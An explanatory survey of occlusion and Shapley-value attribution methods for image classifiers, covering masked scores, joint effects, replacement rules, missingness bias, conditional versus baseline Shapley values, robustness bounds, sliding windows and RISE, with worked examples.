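# Occlusion and Shapley-Value Attribution for Image Models, and the Case for Scoring Groups of Regions

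## Image regions, masks and the score of a masked image

Occlusion and Shapley-value attribution are two families of methods for explaining the output of an image model. Both hide parts of an image, run the model on what is left, and convert the changes in its output into scores for the parts. In their basic form, they treat the model as a black box and use only its outputs.

The model is usually an image classifier, a program (today nearly always a neural network) that takes a picture as a grid of numbers and returns one number, called a logit, for each class on a fixed list, such as "pomeranian" or "tennis ball". The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one. The network that Zeiler and Fergus (2013) studied in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* is typical. It takes a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels and returns a probability for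 each of the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

A user cannot tell from a high probability for the right class which part of the image produced it, and classifiers often rely on shortcuts. *Seeing Through Distractions* (Nagarajan, Yamauchi and Kera, 2026) collects several examples from earlier work: a wolf-versus-husky classifier that relied on snow in the background, animal classifiers that relied on water, and models that responded to a source tag in the photograph. Measuring accuracy on test images that contain the same shortcuts would not reveal the problem. To check whether a network was using the object or just its surroundings, Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square over the image. In a photograph of a pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face sharply lowered the probability of "pomeranian", and "tennis ball" became the most probable label.

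An attribution is a list of numbers, one for each part of the image, that measure how much that part contributed to a particular output. The number is positive if the part supported the class and negative if it counted against it. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, distinguish this narrow task from explanation in general, which also includes rules, comparable examples and other kinds of justification. Hiding parts of the image is one of several ways to compute an attribution. Gradient methods, for instance, use how the output responds to very small changes in each pixel.

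*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) traces the reasoning behind hiding image regions to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which tests whether an outcome changes when one circumstance is removed and the rest are kept. Psychologists call this a subtractive counterfactual. It can only identify causes of the model's output. If the wolf score falls when the snow is hidden, we can conclude that the classifier uses snow, but we can't conclude anything about wolves themselves.

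### Pixels, patches, superpixels and groups

A region is any part of an image that a method hides or shows as one unit. The smallest region is a pixel, a single point of the grid, which in a colour image is stored as three numbers. A 224 by 224 image has 50,176 pixels.

A patch is a square block of pixels. Patches became a natural unit with the vision transformer, which Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*. This type of network starts by cutting its input into patches. An image of height H and width W yields HW/P² patches of side P. With patches of 16 by 16 pixels, a 224 by 224 image becomes a 14 by 14 grid of 196 patches. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) uses the patches in this grid as the units to score.

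A superpixel is a connected set of pixels of similar colour, produced by a segmentation algorithm. The most common algorithm is SLIC (Simple Linear Iterative Clustering), which describes each pixel by five numbers, three for colour and two for position. It places a chosen number of cluster centres evenly over the image, assigns pixels to nearby centres, moves each centre to the mean of its pixels, and repeats the last two steps. *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025) explains that this reduces many thousands of pixels to a few hundred superpixels whose borders tend to follow those of objects.

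Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi (2026), in *MorphoSHAP*, object that a superpixel may split one structure or merge several, that patch borders follow a grid regardless of the image's content, and that single pixels are precisely located but mean little on their own. More basically, they argue that changing the unit changes the explanation itself, because the scores then belong to different things. A heatmap over patches and a heatmap over superpixels therefore measure different things about the same prediction, even when both are calculated the same way.

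A region is a part of the image that a method can hide separately, and a group is a set of regions that receives one score. For example, a superpixel is a region if the method always hides it whole, but a group if the method can hide each of its pixels separately and reports one score for all of them. Groups may overlap, or they may form a partition, in which every region belongs to exactly one group.

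### The masked score

A mask is a list that assigns each region a 1 if it stays visible and a 0 if it is hidden. The visible regions form a set S. Applying the mask produces a masked image x_S, which keeps the regions in S and replaces the others with some value, such as grey. The replacement is necessary because an ordinary network has no input value that represents a missing region.

The masked score v(S) is the model's output for the chosen class on the masked image:

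v(S) = f_c(x_S)

Here f_c is the output for class c. As Nagarajan and colleagues stress, the class stays the same for every mask, even when the masked image would receive a different label. The class also has to be stated, because a region that supports one class may suppress another. In the photograph of the pomeranian, the ball would probably affect the score for "tennis ball" quite differently from the score for "pomeranian".

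All the methods in the two families begin from masked scores and differ in how they produce and combine them. Covert and colleagues found that 26 published methods, some for images and some for tabular data, fit a single scheme with three choices: how the method removes a feature from the input, which behaviour of the model it records, and how it summarises the recorded numbers. Most methods for images record the output for one class, but a method can also record the model's error against the true label, or its average error over a whole dataset. The summary is necessary because nobody can read a separate score for every possible mask. The table places six of the 26 methods in the scheme.

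| Method | What replaces a removed region | What the method records | How it summarises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | zeros | score of one class | fall in the score without the region |
| CXPlain | zeros | error against the true label | rise in the error without the region |
| RISE | zeros | score of one class | mean score over random masks that keep the region |
| LIME (for images) | a default value such as grey | score of one class | coefficients of a fitted sum |
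| SHAP | an average over other possible values | score of one class | Shapley value |
| Meaningful Perturbations | blur | score of one class | a small set of regions whose removal lowers the score |

The first five methods give every region a number. Meaningful Perturbations selects a set of regions, which Covert and colleagues regard as a coarse attribution with two possible values, in or out. Many methods are similar under this scheme. For example, occlusion and RISE differ only in the summary, and occlusion and CXPlain differ only in what they record. The choices are independent, and Covert and colleagues recombined them to build more than 60 new methods.

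These choices affect the user. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They argue that such disagreement often comes from assumptions the user never sees, and that it can occur even when neither explanation contains a mistake.

The scheme takes the list of features as given, and none of its three choices covers how to define them. This is reasonable for a medical record, where age is one feature and blood pressure another, but an image has no such list beyond its pixels. Someone has to choose the regions, and Prabhakaran and colleagues are right to treat this as a separate design decision.

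### An example with four regions

Suppose a classifier returns a score for "dog" on an image divided into four equal regions. A and B are the two halves of a dog's face, C is a ball, and D is background. The numbers are invented, and simple enough to check by hand. The score is the sum of three terms:

- 0.6 if A and B are both visible
- 0.3 if A, B and C are all visible
- 0.1 if C is visible

Four regions allow 2⁴ = 16 masks. The background never changes the score, so the eight sets without D contain everything of interest.

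| Visible regions | v(S) |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| A | 0 |
| B | 0 |
| C | 0.1 |
| A, B | 0.6 |
| A, C | 0.1 |
| B, C | 0.1 |
| A, B, C | 1.0 |
| A, B, C, D (the whole image) | 1.0 |

In this example, half of the face alone adds nothing to the score, and the whole face alone adds 0.6. The ball adds 0.1 to the score of an otherwise empty image but 0.4 if the face is already visible, because it also completes the set A, B, C. A region's contribution therefore depends on which other regions are visible.

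The joint effect of a set of regions is the part of the score that appears only when every region of the set is visible. Game theorists know it as the Harsanyi dividend. To compute it, start with the smallest sets and subtract from each set's score whatever the smaller sets inside it already account for. For A and B this gives v(A, B) − v(A) − v(B) + v(none) = 0.6. Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues (2026), in *H-Sets*, give the general formula, with the sum running over all subsets S of the set T:

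I(T) = Σ (−1)^(|T| − |S|) v(S)

|T| is the number of regions in T, so the signs alternate with the size of the subset. For A, B and C the formula yields 1.0 − 0.6 − 0.1 − 0.1 + 0 + 0 + 0.1 − 0 = 0.3. For A and C it yields 0.1 − 0 − 0.1 + 0 = 0, as it should, because no term of the example needs exactly those two. The calculation recovers the three terms from the table of scores alone.

Sarpong and Commey recall a standard result that applies beyond this example. If a masked score is zero for the empty set, it is a weighted sum of all-or-nothing terms, each of which switches on when a particular set of regions is fully visible. The weights are the joint effects, and *HarsanyiNet* (2023) describes each of them as an AND relation among the regions of a set. In a real network, the fully masked image generally has a nonzero score, and the joint effects then add up to v(all) − v(none). The example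 is artificial because only three of its fifteen possible terms are nonzero.

A joint effect can also be negative, which is a sign that the regions are redundant. If either half of the face were enough for a score of 1, each half would have an effect of 1 by itself, and the pair would have a joint effect of −1, which removes the double counting.

Joint effects also depend on whether the score is a logit or a probability, so a claim that two regions "interact" is incomplete unless it names the output. For example, in a classifier with two classes, two regions might each add 2 to a logit that starts at −4. They have no joint effect on the logit. The probability is about 0.02 with neither region, 0.12 with either one and 0.50 with both, which makes a joint effect of about 0.28.

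### Too many masks, and too few numbers

There are two reasons to score groups of regions instead of single regions. The simpler one is that the number of masks doubles with every added region. Four regions have 16 masks, the 196 patches of a 14 by 14 grid have about 10⁵⁹, and 50,176 separate pixels have a number of masks more than 15,000 digits long. Some methods avoid this problem. Covert and colleagues point out that a method that removes one region at a time needs only one masked image per region. The Shapley value, which averages a region's contribution over all the orders in which the regions could appear, in principle uses every mask. Fewer, larger regions reduce the computation this takes.

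The other difficulty would remain even with unlimited computation. An attribution over single regions gives one number per region, but joint effects belong to sets of regions. The Shapley value counts joint effects and divides them among the regions involved, so Mehrotra and colleagues' complaint that most attribution methods capture only what each feature does in isolation is too strong for it. The division still loses information. Sarpong and Commey work through a model whose output is the product x₁x₂, with both inputs equal to 1 and a reference value of 0, and the Shapley value gives each input a half. The model (x₁ + x₂)/2 would have the same Shapley values. But removing one input lowers the product to 0 and the average only to a half, so a user cannot tell from the Shapley values which drop to expect.

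*Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2023) measures this loss with the insertion error, which is the gap between the true change in output for a set of visible features and the sum of those features' scores. In the dog example, suppose we use only the masks that show A, B, or both. If each half has a score of 0.3, the error is 0 for the whole face and 0.3 for each half. If each half has a score of 0, the error is 0 for each half and 0.6 for the whole face. The three errors add up to at least 0.6 for any pair of scores.

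You et al. prove a lower bound of this kind for sums of two products that share some features, and they calculate that the smallest achievable total error grows exponentially with the number of features. This total covers all possible sets of features, and the number of sets itself doubles with each added feature. The growth therefore does not imply that single scores become less accurate for a typical masked image, and the firmer result is that some error is unavoidable.

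Scoring groups of regions can remove this error. If a group's score counts only when the whole group is visible, then scores of 0.6 for {A, B}, 0.3 for {A, B, C} and 0.1 for {C} reproduce all sixteen masked scores exactly. You et al. prove more generally that a polynomial with m terms needs at most m groups for zero error, provided that the groups match the terms. In the example, the groups come from the formula, and they overlap. We have no such formula for a real network, and deriving one from its masked scores would require scoring the image under every mask.

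## What replaces a hidden region

Every masked score depends on what fills the hidden regions. Most of the common rules fit a formula that Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, use to compare them:

v(S) = average of f_c(x_S, z), with z drawn from a distribution q

Here x_S is the visible part of the image and z is the content that fills the rest. A fixed z, such as plain grey, is called a baseline. In marginal removal, z comes from other images in the dataset, regardless of what the visible part shows. In conditional removal, z comes only from content that could plausibly accompany the visible part.

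In the dog example, suppose only A, one half of the face, is visible. Grey fill leaves half a face next to grey blocks. Marginal removal might put part of a car where the other half should be. Conditional removal would usually complete the face, raising v(A) from 0 to at least 0.6. The example's table of scores therefore assumes a rule such as grey fill.

| What happens to the hidden region | Question that the masked score answers |
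|---|---|
| Zeros, black or grey | What does the model return when a plain colour covers the region? |
| Dataset mean | What does it return when the region has the average colour of the training images? |
| Blur | What does it return when the region loses its fine detail? |
| Samples from other images (marginal) | What does it return on average when unrelated content fills the region? |
| Generated content (conditional) | What output should we expect if we know only the visible regions? |
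| Dropped patch tokens | What does a vision transformer return from the remaining patches alone? |
| Retraining with masks | What can a model that has learned from masked images predict from the visible regions? |

Some of these rules overlap in practice because many image pipelines subtract the dataset mean from every pixel, so a zero stands for the mean colour rather than black. A fixed fill needs one run of the model per mask, while marginal removal needs many. Conditional removal also needs a model of which contents go together, as Sarpong and Commey note about Prediction Difference Analysis, a conditional version of occlusion. Lin and colleagues used only fixed fills in their image experiments because the alternatives take a lot of computation and are less common for images.

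### How black patches mislead a network

A network may treat black or grey fill as content, even though it looks neutral to a person. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) call the resulting distortion missingness bias in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*. They removed more and more patches of 16 by 16 pixels from 10,000 ImageNet validation images, either at random or in order of a rough measure of relevance.

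Jain and colleagues compared two networks of similar size. ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 26 million parameters, slides small filters over a complete grid of pixels, so the researchers had to paint the removed patches black. ViT-S, a vision transformer with 22 million parameters, converts each patch into a token, a list of numbers that encodes the patch's content and position. It can process any number of tokens, so the researchers removed a patch by leaving out its token.

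With half of the patches black, many of the ResNet's predictions fell into a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. A photograph covered in black squares does look a bit like a crossword. The transformer's predictions stayed spread almost evenly over the classes. The ResNet's predictions also changed quickly when the least relevant patches were blacked out first, so the loss of important content can't be the main cause of the changes. Jain and colleagues used WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning, to measure how far each new label was from the old one. Once a quarter of the image was black, the ResNet's predictions were largely unrelated to the picture, while the transformer's new labels were still related to the old ones.

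This comparison changes both the network and the way of hiding, but Jain and colleagues also tested the transformer with patches painted black. It still showed much less bias than the ResNet, and dropping tokens reduced the bias further. Part of the advantage therefore comes from the transformer itself. For the ResNet, the dataset's mean colour and random colours were about as bad as black. Blur was better, but it only partly hides a region. Jain and colleagues could still roughly recognise completely blurred images.

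The bias also affects explanations. LIME explains a prediction by fitting a weighted sum to the model's scores on randomly masked images. Jain and colleagues ran it with 1,000 masks per image and eight fill colours, then compared the top-ranked patches for each of the 28 pairs of colours. For the ResNet, the lists agreed little better than random ones. The transformer's lists agreed perfectly, but this proves little, because its patches were hidden by dropping their tokens, which involves no fill colour.

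In a more informative test, Jain and colleagues removed the top-ranked patches and counted how often the prediction changed. On the ResNet, removing the patches ranked highest by its own LIME explanation changed the prediction about as often as using the explanations of two other networks or a random order. On the transformer, its own explanation clearly did best.

They also retrained the ResNet on images with half of the patches blacked out. This largely removed the bias, and the network's own explanation then did better than the others. But the retrained network is a different one, and Jain and colleagues point out that what we learn about it might not hold for the original.

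### Remedies since 2022

Later work has found missingness bias in transformers too, at least when the hidden patches are black. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, trained a vision transformer to detect tumours in brain scans. For one scan, it correctly predicted "tumor" from the full image but switched to "healthy" when they blacked out irrelevant patches and left the tumour visible. The shift towards "healthy" persisted when they did not black out the central patches, where tumours are most likely.

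Sridhar and colleagues measure the bias by comparing how often the model predicts each class c on masked images, p′(c), and on complete ones, p(c):

bias = Σ p′(c) log(p′(c) / p(c))

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of frequencies match. It is a coarse measure because the frequencies could shift even without bias. If a random mask covers the tumour, for example, "healthy" is a sensible prediction.

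Sridhar and colleagues' remedy, MCal, corrects the network's outputs without changing the network. It replaces the list of logits z with Wz + b, where W is a matrix and b a list of constants. They fit both so that the corrected prediction on a masked image matches the original prediction on the complete image. The fitting problem is convex, so standard methods converge to the best solution. With m classes, they must fit m² + m numbers, which is six for two classes but about a million for ImageNet's 1,000, where overfitting becomes a risk. The bias from masking depends strongly on how much of the image is hidden, so they recommend a separate correction for each hidden fraction.

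MCal often reduced the bias more than either retraining or a transformer modified to leave out hidden patches, although retraining did best on the brain scans. The success of such a simple correction suggests that much of the bias is a general push towards certain classes. However, MCal is fitted to predict the complete image's label even when the mask covers the tumour, so it could also hide a real loss of evidence.

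Another option is to train the model with masks, so that users explain the same model they use. In *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability*, Formby, Wang and Smith (2026) trained a classifier on both complete and masked images, filling the hidden areas with random noise that had the same mean and spread as the image. On ImageNet, the classifier reached 69.8% accuracy on complete images and 68.0% on masked ones, compared with 70.2% for an ordinary network of the same type. The gap was larger on CIFAR-100, a set of tiny images, where the classifier reached 67.0% on masked images, compared with 75.5% for the ordinary network. A second network chooses the masks, so their shapes might reveal the label.

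### One theorem, several Shapley values

Supporters of the Shapley value often cite a theorem that it is the only method with certain desirable properties. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, object that the theorem takes the table of scores v(S) as given. Each replacement rule produces a different table from the same model, and each table has its own Shapley value. *InstaSHAP* (2025) calls the three main versions baseline, marginal and conditional Shapley values.

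Sundararajan and Najmi's simplest example has two inputs, x and y, and a model that returns y² and never uses x. Almost all the data points are (1, 1) or (1, 2), in equal numbers, and a tiny fraction are (5, 5). The task is to explain why the output at (5, 5) is 25 when the average output is about 2.5.

Under conditional removal, x = 5 implies y = 5, because no other data point has this x. So v(x), v(y) and v(x, y) are all 25, while v(none) is 2.5. Whichever input comes first receives the whole difference of 22.5, and the other receives nothing. Averaged over the two orders, each gets 11.25, so half of the credit goes to x, which the model never uses. The other two rules give x nothing. The table uses (1, 1) as the fixed baseline.

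| Replacement rule | Credit for x | Credit for y |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | 24 |
| Marginal | 0 | 22.5 |
| Conditional | 11.25 | 11.25 |

The same thing happened when Sundararajan and Najmi fitted a linear model of disease progression to real data, the records of 442 diabetes patients. The model used only three of the ten features, but conditional removal also gave credit to the other seven, while Baseline Shapley gave them zero.

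Conditional removal also has a practical problem. The obvious method is to average the model's output over all data points that match the visible features exactly. If no other data point shares any feature value with the input being explained, every v(S) except v(none) equals the full output, and all features get the same score. Sundararajan and Najmi note that a tiny amount of noise in the diabetes data would cause this. Two photographs almost never contain an identical patch, so conditional removal on images needs a learned approximation, and errors in the approximation become errors in the attribution.

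Sundararajan and Najmi prefer Baseline Shapley, and prove that it is the only method that satisfies a longer list of properties, including that unused features get zero. But their proof takes the baseline as given, and the choice of baseline matters on images. With a black baseline, for example, a region that is already black always gets a score of zero, however much the model relies on it. *From Abstract to Actionable* (2025) compares zeros, means, and marginal and conditional removal on tabular data, where the choice also changes how important each feature appears.

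### The case for conditional removal

Supporters of conditional removal reply that the other rules test a model on inputs it would never meet in practice. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) gives the example of a classifier that tends to predict "dog" for any image with many random black pixels. If we explain a photograph of a dog by blacking out pixels, this quirk could strongly affect the scores, although it has no effect on ordinary photographs. Filled-in inputs are called "on-manifold" if they resemble real data and "off-manifold" if they don't.

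Someone can also exploit this gap by building a model that matches another on all real inputs but behaves differently on masked ones, to hide its use of a sensitive feature from LIME or SHAP. Lin and colleagues cite evidence from *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) that conditional removal can expose such a feature. That paper also introduces two ways to compute conditional Shapley values, by training a model either to fill in the missing features or to predict v(S) directly. Covert and colleagues argue that only conditional removal is consistent with the standard axioms of probability.

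Crediting an unused input also looks less strange in a case that Lin and colleagues construct, where two inputs are always equal. One model gives the first input a weight of 5 and the second a weight of 0, and another model reverses the weights. The models always return the same output on real data. Conditional removal gives them the same attribution, while the other rules give them different ones. Conditional removal is right if an attribution should describe how the model behaves in practice, but wrong if it should identify the input that the model uses.

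Conditional removal can mislead a user who is looking for a shortcut and so wants to know which regions the model uses. In the dog example, suppose the background D is a lawn that appears in the data only in photographs of dogs with balls. Given only the lawn, a good generator would fill in a dog and a ball, so v(D) would be 1 even though the model never uses D. If each of the four regions implies the others in this way, the first region in each ordering gets all the credit, and averaging over orderings gives each region a quarter. The user would wrongly conclude that the classifier relies on the lawn.

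Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, argue that off-manifold values depend on irrelevant behaviour of the model and that on-manifold values depend too much on the data distribution. Their compromise, ManifoldShap, evaluates the model only on inputs that resemble real data. For images, this requires a way to decide which partly hidden images are realistic enough.

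### Small regions and large ones

The size of the regions matters under all of these rules. If a method hides a single pixel, the neighbouring pixels reveal its colour almost exactly. Conditional removal then puts nearly the same pixel back, so the pixel's occlusion score is close to zero even if the model uses it. Replacing the pixel with grey rarely changes the output much either. Hiding a whole group removes information that the surroundings can't supply, but it leaves a larger unnatural area whose outline can carry information. For example, if a group follows the border of a dog, a grey fill leaves a dog-shaped hole.

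Jain and colleagues repeated their experiment with patches between 14 and 56 pixels wide. The ResNet showed missingness bias at every size, but less with very large patches, possibly because they create fewer artificial edges. Hiding half of a 224 by 224 pixel image takes 98 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, with up to 6,272 pixels of border, but only 8 patches of 56 by 56, with up to 1,792. The ResNet was still heavily biased when they blacked out 50 superpixels instead of square patches.

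Dropping tokens avoids the edges created by painting over a region, but it can't hide anything smaller than the area one token covers. This limit doesn't affect *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025), which scores each of 196 patches by leaving out its token. Jain and colleagues used superpixels and dropped every token that a superpixel touched, so they removed slightly more than they intended. *SpurLens* (2025) drops tokens in language models that also accept images, and the smallest unit it can drop in one of them, Qwen2-VL, is 28 by 28 pixels. Dropping tokens also leaves the remaining ones in their positions, so the shape of the gap could still influence the output.

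*Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) reviews work that replaces lesions in medical scans with generated healthy tissue, and argues that such images stay close to real data. But generated content causes difficulties when regions are very small or very large. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) fills hidden regions with Stable Diffusion, an image generator. The generator fills scattered single pixels poorly, so the method uses patches of 16 by 16 pixels. When more than half of the image is hidden, the generator often adds another object, so the method stops at 50%. This limit is a serious problem for Shapley values, which also need scores for images that are almost entirely hidden. Occlusion usually stays well below the limit because it hides one region at a time.

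### How far an attribution can move

Lin and colleagues also prove a limit on how much an attribution can change when the image changes slightly. They assume the model is Lipschitz continuous, meaning its outputs for two inputs x and x′ differ by at most L times the distance between those inputs. With baseline or marginal removal, the same Lipschitz bound holds for every masked score.

Occlusion scores and Shapley values are weighted sums of masked scores, in which the positive weights add up to 1 and the negative weights to −1. Each region's score can therefore change by at most 2L‖x − x′‖. For the whole list φ of d scores, taking the square root of the sum of squares gives

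‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ ≤ 2√d · L · ‖x − x′‖

For RISE, which averages the scores of masks that keep a region, the factor is √d because RISE has no negative weights. Conditional removal has a weaker guarantee because a change in the visible part also changes what fills the rest. The constant L becomes L + 2BM, where B is the largest possible size of the output (1 for a probability) and M is an upper limit on how quickly the distribution of the filled-in content can change.

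The order reverses when the model changes and the image stays the same. If f and f′ are two models, then

‖φ(f) − φ(f′)‖ ≤ 2√d · max |f − f′|

The maximum covers all possible inputs, including unrealistic ones, under baseline or marginal removal, but only realistic inputs under conditional removal. This is why the two models with swapped weights receive the same attribution under conditional removal. Conditional removal therefore protects better against a manipulated model, but its guarantee against small changes to the image is weaker.

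Lin and colleagues acknowledge that these worst-case bounds are often far too cautious. In one synthetic test with two perfectly correlated inputs, the bound for conditional removal was infinite, although the changes they measured were finite. The bounds are still useful because they suggest that a smoother model should have more stable attributions. In experiments on several image datasets, training with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, did make the attributions more stable.

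The bounds extend to groups that form a partition, with the number of groups g replacing d. The factor 2√d is 448 for the 50,176 pixels of a 224 by 224 image and 28 for its 196 patches, but much of this reduction comes from having fewer scores to add up. The limit for each score is 2L‖x − x′‖ in both cases. Grouping lowers that limit only if L is smaller for masks that hide whole groups, which Lin and colleagues consider possible but do not prove.

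## Occlusion and random masking

After choosing a replacement value, a user has to decide which regions to hide together and how to turn the masked scores into one number per region. Sliding-window occlusion, the simplest option, hides one square at a time. RISE and LIME hide many randomly chosen regions at once.

### The sliding window

Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In a map of these probabilities, the lowest values mark the parts the network relies on most.

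They also plotted the most probable label at each position, which showed that the prediction changed from "pomeranian" to "tennis ball" when the dog's face was covered. The probability map alone would show the drop in the probability of "pomeranian", but not which class replaced it as the most probable.

In a second photograph, labelled "car wheel", one of the network's late layers responded most strongly to the text on the car, but the probability of "car wheel" was most sensitive to the wheel. Occlusion measures a region's effect on the output, which can therefore differ from how strongly the region activates part of the network.

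The cost depends on the window's width w and on the stride s, the number of pixels the window moves at each step. For a square image of side L, the number of model runs is

1 + ((L − w)/s + 1)²

with one run for the complete image and one for each position. If the stride equals the width, the windows don't overlap and the formula becomes 1 + (L/w)², as Danese, Lombardi and Di Noia (2026), in *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels*, give it. The table applies the general formula to an image of 224 by 224 pixels.

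| Window | Stride | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| 5 by 5 | 1 | 48,401 |
| 29 by 29 | 3 | 4,357 |
| 64 by 64 | 8 | 442 |
| 16 by 16 | 16 | 197 |

When windows overlap, each pixel lies under several of them. *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time* (2026) uses a 5 by 5 window with a stride of 1 and gives each pixel the average score of all the windows that cover it. A larger stride takes less computation but makes the map coarser. *Contextual Prediction Difference Analysis for Explaining Individual Image Classifications* (2019), which describes a related method, warns of a jagged "sawtooth" look at large strides but finds it negligible for strides from 1 to 5. With a 29-pixel window, moving from a stride of 1 to a stride of 5 cuts the number of positions from 38,416 to 1,600, so the smallest stride is rarely worth the extra computation.

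### What each window size misses

The width of the window matters more, because it determines what the method can detect. Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, tested this with a tennis ball on a black background. When the ball was 84 pixels wide, windows of 5, 17 and 29 pixels produced blank maps, because even the largest covers only about 15% of the ball and the network could still recognise the rest. When the ball was 19 pixels wide, it appeared on the map at every window size, but the marked area grew with the window. A 53-pixel window touches a 19-pixel ball from 71 horizontal positions, so the map can show the ball at almost four times its true width.

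No window width is a safe default, because a user doesn't know in advance how large the important part of the image is. *Grad-CAM* (2016) compares windows from 10 to 90 pixels wide and chooses 35 as a good compromise between a sharp map and a smooth one. That choice is based on how the map looks, and a map can look good at a width that misses what the network uses. Bansal and colleagues found that changing the width by one pixel left the maps nearly identical, but their accuracy in locating the object varied by about 10% of its average for two standard networks.

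Window size is harder to choose for large images. With 16-pixel windows side by side, an image of 8,192 by 8,192 pixels needs 262,145 runs. Keeping the number of windows fixed makes each one larger, so a small piece of evidence shares its window with a lot of irrelevant content. Danese and colleagues measured the effect on crops of lymph-node scans between 512 and 8,192 pixels wide. They calculated how often a method scores a random tumour pixel above a random pixel outside the tumour, where guessing gives 0.5. Occlusion reached 0.57, LIME 0.60 and RISE 0.62. A map that gives higher scores to the centre of every image reached 0.68. The test assumes that the classifier relies on the tumour, which is plausible but not certain. Either way, a user would have learned little from any of the three methods about where the tumour was.

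### Counting joint effects too often, or not at all

Occlusion has a more basic problem than the choice of window size. It hides one region at a time, so it tests each region only against an otherwise complete image. In the dog example, the complete image scores 1.0. Hiding either A or B leaves only the ball's 0.1, so A and B each have an occlusion score of 0.9. Hiding the ball, C, leaves 0.6, so C scores 0.4. Hiding the background, D, changes nothing, so D scores 0.

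The four scores add up to 2.2, although the model's output is only 1.0. Hiding any member of a set destroys the set's whole joint effect, so a region's occlusion score is the sum of the joint effects of all the sets that contain it. The 0.6 for the face counts twice, once for each half, and the 0.3 for the face with the ball counts three times:

2 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.1 = 2.2

The two scores of 0.9 mostly reflect the same evidence, though a user might read them as two separate pieces of strong evidence. Hiding both halves together lowers the output by only 0.9, while the two scores add up to 1.8.

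Redundancy causes the opposite error. Suppose an image contains two dogs, E and F, and either one is enough for an output of 1. Hiding one dog changes nothing because the other is still visible, so both regions have an occlusion score of 0, even though hiding both lowers the output from 1 to 0. The pair's negative joint effect cancels each dog's own effect. The large tennis ball is probably redundant in the same way, with many parts that can each replace the one under the window.

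Covert and colleagues make the same point about correlated features, which can all score near zero even though they matter a great deal together. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) found the same problem in text classifiers in *Why Should I Trust You?*. They trained classifiers of product reviews that used at most ten words per review, so they knew which words mattered, and checked how many each explanation method recovered. When the classifier was a decision tree, a method that removed words one by one did much worse than LIME, because changing a single word often had no effect on the prediction.

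Showing one region at a time, instead of hiding one, reverses the errors. Each of the two dogs then gets its full score of 1, but each half of the dog's face gets 0, because neither half alone raises the model's score. The scores for regions A to D add up to only 0.1.

This is the first argument for hiding groups. Hiding E and F together reveals the evidence that hiding them separately missed. But it is hard to know which regions to combine. An image with 196 patches has 19,110 pairs and more than 1.2 million sets of three. Redundant evidence may also lie in distant parts of the image, and a larger window helps only if the regions are neighbours.

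### RISE

Random masking avoids choosing the groups by hiding many different combinations. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, score a region by the average output over the random masks that leave it visible. With N masks, each of which shows a region with probability p, the score of region i is

RISE(i) = (1 / pN) × Σ v(S)

where the sum runs over the sampled masks S that include i. The product pN is the number of masks expected to show the region. If masks that show a region tend to have high scores, the region is probably important.

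Petsiuk and colleagues start each mask as a 7-by-7 grid and make each cell visible or hidden with equal probability. They enlarge the grid to slightly more than the size of the image, blending neighbouring cells smoothly, and crop it to the image's size at a random offset. The blending avoids sharp artificial edges because pixels near a cell's border are only partly dimmed. The coarse grid reduces the number of possible patterns from 2⁵⁰¹⁷⁶ to 2⁴⁹, not counting the random offsets. Because the offset varies, the final map can show finer detail than the cells, even though each mask hides large blocks.

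Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a photograph of several sheep in which a network also detected a cow. The RISE map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep, and they suggest that the network had seen too few black sheep in training.

RISE used 4,000 masks per image for VGG16, an older convolutional network, and 8,000 for ResNet-50. It beat both a sliding window and LIME on the insertion and deletion tests, which the same paper introduced, but it also ran the model many more times. The sliding window, 64 pixels wide with a stride of 8, took about 440 runs per image, and LIME used 1,000.

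Pihlgren and Främling (2024), in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, make a fairer comparison. They explained 1,000 ImageNet photographs for three networks with more than 300 combinations of masks, regions and formulas, dividing each image into about 49 regions. Their quality score, a percentage, is high if the output changes little when low-ranked pixels are removed and drops sharply when high-ranked ones are removed. With at most 50 runs, hiding one region at a time scored 13.3 and RISE's formula with random masks scored 16.0. RISE's formula reached 22.9 with 400 random masks and 25.6 with 4,000 to 8,000. Random masks therefore have a small advantage for the same number of runs, and most of the improvement comes from using more of them, although going beyond 400 added much less.

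### The Banzhaf value

In the dog example, if each region is visible half the time, the average score of the masks that show A is

0.6 × ½ + 0.3 × ¼ + 0.1 × ½ = 0.425

B has the same score, and C has 0.325. The background D has a score of 0.2375 even though the model never uses it. This is the average output over all sixteen masks, because showing or hiding D does not change the output. RISE gives every irrelevant region this average, so a positive RISE score does not mean that a region supports the class.

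Results from Danese and colleagues fit this explanation. On photographs of defective industrial parts from a dataset called Real-IAD, RISE ranked defect pixels above other pixels 96% of the time, compared with 82% for occlusion. But only 3.1% of the total score in the RISE maps fell on the defects, about the same as the 2.9% for a random map and far below the 30% for occlusion. The RISE maps had a nearly constant background score that was much larger than the difference between defect pixels and other pixels.

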